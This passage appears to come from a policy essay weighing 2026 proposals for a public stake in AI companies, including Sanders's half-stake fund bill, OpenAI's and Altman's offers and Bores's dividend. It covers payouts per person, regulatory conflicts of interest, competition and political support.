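Chaudhary tries to stay close to the oil case. He argues that future AI systems will improve themselves with less and less human input, and that wealth nobody made by hand cannot fairly belong to one person or company. He says we should treat it as a commons, like a natural resource. But ownership does not usually depend on how much human work went into something. A farmer owns the wheat from a fully automated farm because she paid for the land, seed and machines. AI companies pay for the computers and electricity, so they could claim ownership on the same grounds.

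### Data, research and inherited knowledge

Other arguments start from what the companies used to build AI. Each points to a different kind of payment, although campaigners often combine them.

AI models learn from books, articles, pictures and computer code that other people made. If a company owes something for using this work, the natural remedy is a licence fee, the nearest thing in AI to Alaska's royalty. The fund corporation's definition of a royalty includes payments for copyrighted material as well as natural resources. But a licence fee belongs to whoever owns the work, so the public could collect fees only for data it owned, such as government records, and it already gives much of that away.

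Sharing the fees among everyone would not give each person much either. If AI companies paid $10 billion a year for data and the government divided it equally, each American would get about $29 a year.

Public research funding is a better reason for public shares. Government grants paid for a good deal of the early research behind modern AI, and a private investor who took similar risks would have expected part of the company. But investors agree on their share beforehand, while the government gave most of its grants without asking for one, and researchers published the results for anyone to use. Demanding shares now would change the terms after the research had proved valuable.

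The argument is stronger for future support. If the government lends an AI company money or helps it build a data centre, it can ask for shares in return, as any investor would. The size of the stake should reflect how much the government put in. That could justify a modest holding in some companies, but not the transfer of half of every company's stock that most Americans supported in the survey Landymore reported.

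The broadest argument is that AI depends on knowledge that people built up over many centuries and nobody alive can claim to have earned. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made a similar case about all income in *UBI and the Flat Tax* (2000). He thought people in rich countries could claim to have earned perhaps a fifth of their income, and the rest came from living in a very productive society. He concluded that a high flat tax should pay for government and an equal income for everyone.

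A tax is the right conclusion from this argument. If everyone inherits the knowledge, everyone has an equal claim, which justifies an equal payment better than a licence fee or an investor's stake does. But the same reasoning applies to drug companies, banks and film studios as much as to AI companies, so on its own it supports higher taxes on large profits generally and gives no reason to single out AI.

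Andrew Leahey, a tax lawyer and Bloomberg Tax columnist, thinks AI differs from earlier software such as Windows in that AI models are built from works like the collected works of Stephen King. He compares training a model to extracting oil and would put the proceeds of a special tax into a national fund. His distinction between AI and other software has some merit, because a model takes in far more of other people's work than any programmer could. But Alaska saves oil money because the oil will run out, and that reason does not apply to knowledge, since a book is still there after a model has learned from it.

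Leahey's proposed tax also shows how hard it is to raise money by applying the analogy. He would tax a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, at millionths or billionths of a penny each, and he expects each large model to yield tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. At a millionth of a penny, however, a model with a trillion parameters would owe $10,000. Raising $100 million from that model would require a rate 10,000 times as high, a hundredth of a penny per parameter, and would provide only about 30 cents for each American.

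## Whether a public stake would reduce the power of a few AI firms

Alaska's fund gives residents money from oil but no say in how the oil companies run their business. A shareholder has a claim on any profit the company pays out and can usually vote on who sits on its board. But some shares carry no votes, and owners can choose not to vote. A public stake in AI could therefore give people income without any control over the companies.

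In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a public fund that would hold voting shares in these companies. He wrote that the votes would let the government block decisions that hurt citizens, and that the fund would spread the wealth. The other main proposals from 2026 are mostly about money.

### Four proposals

On June 18, 2026, Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the Senate. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment, advanced robotics, or AI models that took at least 10^25 calculations to train. Each company would have to issue enough new shares to give the government half its equity. As the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would issue 100 more to the Treasury. An owner of 20 original shares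 would go from holding 20 percent of the company to 10 percent. The government would get half of every class of share, including any founders' shares that carry extra votes.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares and fill as many board seats as the shares allow. The president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders. The commission's representatives could put worker welfare, public safety and other public aims ahead of profit.

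The Congressional Research Service warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz defend the idea, which they proposed before Sanders took it up. They point out that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. That case helps show that a tax need not be paid in cash, but it did not involve giving the government a vote on how to run a company.

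OpenAI published its own plan in April 2026. In *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels quotes the company's call for a Public Wealth Fund, which could invest in AI companies and businesses that use AI, and pay the returns to citizens. The plan leaves open how the fund would be financed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain value pay a yearly tax, in shares, worth 2.5 percent of their market value. A fund that kept all the shares would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after about 27 years.

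Altman's reported offer in the summer of 2026 was much smaller. OpenAI would donate 5 percent of its shares, worth $42.6 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Altman wanted the other leading American AI developers to give the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*.

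In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who was running for Congress, describes a dividend that would start only if AI did serious economic damage. He would set triggers such as a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work. Part of the money would come from a tax on tokens, the units in which companies measure AI use, and part from changes to how the government taxes labour and AI investment. The rest would come from warrants, which would let the government buy shares later at a fixed price.

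Suppose a share costs $100 and a warrant lets the government buy it for $300. If the price rises to $500, the government makes $200. If it never passes $300, the warrant is worthless. Bores wants the warrants to pay off when AI companies succeed hugely at replacing workers. But if competition kept AI cheap, employers could replace many workers while AI shares stayed below $300, though the token tax would still bring in money.

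| Proposal | Public stake | Source of funds | Votes | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% of each covered company | One-time tax in new shares | Full votes and board seats | 5% of the fund's value a year, if Congress approves |
| OpenAI's paper | Not specified | Left open | Not specified | Returns could go to citizens |
| Altman's reported offer | 5% of OpenAI, perhaps of other developers | Donated shares | Unsettled | Unsettled |
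| Bores's dividend | Warrants, amount not specified | Token tax, warrants, tax reform | None unless the government buys the shares | Cash, retraining and AI oversight, after a trigger |

### How much each person would get

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, puts the fund's expected value at $7 trillion. A 5 percent annual payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The same payout on Altman's $42.6 billion would be about $6 each. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth $1 trillion and both gave 5 percent, the payout would be about $15 each.

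Paying the $1,030 would require cash, and Munis (2026), in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable. Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, support a fund like the senator's, but they expect the shares to pay only tens of billions of dollars a year in dividends. At $50 billion a year, each American would get about $147.

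Selling shares could make up the difference, although the bill says that payouts may not require it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think a fund this large could sell shares regularly without losing influence. That seems optimistic, because a fund that sold 5 percent of its holding every year would own 30 percent of each company after a decade, down from 50. It might still be the largest shareholder, but selling shares to fund the cheques would reduce its voting power.

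Share prices can also fall. The bill covers companies that make AI chips, and chip makers' shares fell in the autumn of 2026. If the whole fund lost 30 percent of its value and stayed at that level for a year, it would be worth $4.9 trillion and the payout would drop to about $720 a person. A family of four would lose more than $1,200. The bill bases each payout on the fund's average value over a single year. A five-year average, which Alaska uses, would limit the first year's cut to about $60 a person.

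Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if values fell. Sanders told reporters, "We're not buying it. We're getting it." The Treasury would not lose money it had spent on the stake, but households that had come to count on the payments would lose some of that money, probably when their retirement savings were falling too. According to IANS, technology companies associated with AI make up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

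The transfer would also cost existing shareholders, including people with pensions. Most of that loss would fall on the rich, since by Gardels's figure the top tenth of Americans own 93 percent of all shares. An equal payout would therefore shift a good deal of wealth to everyone else, even if it were well below $1,030.

### Whether ownership would weaken regulation

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the senator's aims but think public ownership could backfire. A government with a large stake in the chip maker Nvidia would gain from higher chip sales just as private investors do. They expect such a government to remove regulations, suppress competition and encourage the use of AI where it isn't appropriate.

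The problem could arise quickly. When Altman's offer became public, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a stake would give the government a vested interest in such decisions. A dividend would give voters the same interest. If a strict safety rule cut the value of a $7 trillion fund by 10 percent, each person's payment would fall by about $100, and the companies would surely tell voters that the rule was the reason.

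Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie's AI Wealth Fund Idea Don't Hold Up* defends the plan and lists the power to steer companies through voting shares among the plan's main purposes. The government could use its votes to push for safer AI or for higher share prices, depending on which it wanted.

Both sides cite Norway, whose oil-financed fund is worth more than $2 trillion. Wilkins and Tucker point out that the Norwegian government has told the fund to push the more than 7,000 companies it invests in towards net-zero emissions by 2050. Sanders and Schneier reply, in effect, that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its own climate policy. Both claims can be true. The fund invests only outside Norway, so it can press foreign companies with few consequences at home, whereas the dependence comes from the oil industry that Norway taxes, partly owns and regulates. An American AI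 fund would put the US government in a similar position with AI companies.

Norway's experience also weakens the case for the alternative that Sanders and Schneier prefer, which is to tax the industry, for instance through an excise on data centres' energy use. A government that relied on such a tax would collect more when data centres used more energy. Still, a tax gives the government less reason to protect any particular company. If customers leave OpenAI for a start-up, the government can tax the start-up, but any shares the government holds in OpenAI lose value.

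The bill tries to limit conflicts of interest. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies or work for them for five years after leaving, and the commission would have to publish its votes. The fund could not bail out a failing company. These rules are sensible, but they mainly deal with the commissioners' own interests and would not stop Congress from wanting a bigger payout.

Keeping a public stake independent of politicians is harder. The Hoover Institution article praises Canada's public pension fund, whose board sets investment policy without elected officials. That works because the fund's job is to earn a return. Sanders's commission would have to choose between profit and public aims, which is a political choice. Politicians who can direct the commission may abuse that power, as Wilkins and Tucker admit when they imagine a government using its board seats to enrich the president's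 family. But shielding it from politicians would also leave voters with little say. Wilkins and Tucker want Congress to supervise how the government votes its shares, which accepts some political interference in return for some accountability.

Foster does not appear to have addressed this objection. But she wants social policy combined with rules for concentrated markets, which suggests she would oppose a dividend offered in exchange for weaker regulation.

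### Whether control would change hands

Altman's proposed 5 percent public stake would do little to change who runs OpenAI. A nonprofit foundation owns 26 percent of the company and legally controls it, according to The Next Web. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect voluntary deals to produce nonvoting shares or contracts for part of the revenue, which officials would negotiate in private and a later administration could cancel. They call this approach a way of bribing Trump to stall regulation. The British magazine Prospect suggests that Altman may consider 5 percent a good deal if it protects OpenAI from regulation.

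These are guesses about motives, and Altman had spoken in favour of a public wealth fund before. But at $6 a person, the public would gain so little that it is fair to ask what OpenAI would get. The sum is also too small to make many voters protective of the company. The greater risk is probably that its executives would grow closer to the officials who regulate it.

With half the shares, the commission could block any proposal on an ordinary majority vote and would need only one other share to pass its own. Founders would lose power, but much of it would go to a single federal body with a stake in every large AI company.

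Public stakes in rival companies could reduce competition between them. Suppose two companies each make $10 billion in profit. One cuts its prices and wins customers, so its profit rises to $12 billion while its rival's falls to $5 billion. The first company's private owners gain, but a fund that owns half of both companies has its share of the profits fall by $1.5 billion, so it would have a financial reason to discourage the price cut. The bill tells the commission to promote fair competition and forbids it to coordinate rivals, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when the government's directors at every company have the same goals.

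Another part of the bill deals with market power more directly. Companies that run both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them, so Google, for example, would have to split its AI work from advertising. But the bill counts data centres, chips and AI models as AI businesses, so one company could still own all three. Start-ups would still need a rule on equal terms like Chao's.

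Foster's remarks suggest that a passive stake would meet only half of her demands, since it would pay people but leave the market concentrated. It is unclear whether she would want the government to vote its shares. Her organisation's antimonopoly proposals don't require the government to own shares.

Sanders and Schneier suggest that governments build and run their own AI models, which private companies would have to match or beat to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built with licensed data and a public supercomputer. They concede that it does not seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Catching up would be expensive, given how much the largest technology companies spend on computing. A cheaper public model could still be good enough for schools or government offices. It would give people a choice that neither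 a dividend nor a board seat provides, and would fit well with the public computing that Foster's colleagues already support.

### Work before cash

Gene Sperling, in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, objects to equal payments altogether, including ones modelled on Alaska's. Sperling was the chief White House economic adviser under Bill Clinton and Barack Obama. He argues that work gives people purpose, social connection and a way to contribute, and that a cheque cannot replace these. He also thinks there is plenty of useful work that nobody pays for. Eight million American students attend schools without a counsellor, and many families cannot find skilled help for a disabled child or a parent with dementia.

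Sperling would use money from AI to create millions of such jobs. He estimates that the country could fund 20 million of them at $75,000 each, add large payments for working families and help for people changing jobs, and still spend about $1 trillion a year less than a universal basic income would cost. But he is comparing his plan with a UBI that costs more than $3 trillion a year. Sanders's $350 billion would pay for about 4.7 million of Sperling's jobs, or give every American $1,030.

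For a person who needs work, one of the jobs Sperling proposes would be worth far more than the dividend. But these jobs take time to set up, and people who lose their jobs need money for the next month's rent. Sperling also accepts that not every displaced worker can or wants to become a carer.

Foster and Sperling agree on several points. Her seven guarantees include dignified work and family care, and he wants Congress to restore the enlarged Child Tax Credit, which she regards as a guaranteed income for families. He also supports antitrust policy, partly to stop a fortunate few from taking too much of the wealth from AI. They disagree mainly about whether aid should have conditions. Sperling wants it to depend on a contribution, which could include unpaid care, whereas Foster wants unconditional cash. Judging from her general position, she would probably welcome the jobs he proposes as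 an addition to an income floor but reject them as a replacement for one.

Some public opinion supports Sperling. He cites Bharat Ramamurti's finding that, if machines could do almost all paid work, Americans would prefer by two to one that aid be tied to effort or contribution.

### Support among voters and in Congress

Voters also seem to like public ownership. In a June 2026 survey, about seven in ten said the government should make AI companies "transfer half of their stock" to a sovereign wealth fund. Schena (2026) gives the question in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, but not the pollster or the number of respondents. This was probably the survey Landymore reported.

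The question's wording may have raised support. According to Schena, it defined a sovereign wealth fund as one that invests surplus state revenues for long-term savings and economic stability. Sanders's fund would instead take shares from companies, and the federal government has no surplus to invest. The question also left out board seats and the cost to existing shareholders, so support for the bill itself may be lower.

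The idea has less support in Congress. Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no action after its referral to the Senate Finance Committee the same day. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to become law under Republican control. The bill will expire with the current Congress in January 2027, so he would have to reintroduce it.

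The Trump administration is interested in a stake but has not agreed on a design. According to Munis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. Axios reported that Altman's offer would probably need an act of Congress. No deal appears to have followed, and Bores's dividend does not seem to have become a bill.

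Democrats gained power in the November midterms but disagree about whether the government should own shares at all. By the midterms, the Trump administration had announced more than $30 billion of investments in nearly 50 deals, mostly in industries such as chips, minerals and energy (Harder, 2026, *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook*). Jennifer Granholm, Joe Biden's energy secretary, was open to taking "a little bit of an ownership slice". Representative Sean Casten of Illinois called buying stakes in public companies "so, so, so dangerous". He did not see how a future president could sell the government's roughly 10 percent of Intel without sinking the share price, and a half stake in the AI industry would be far harder to sell.
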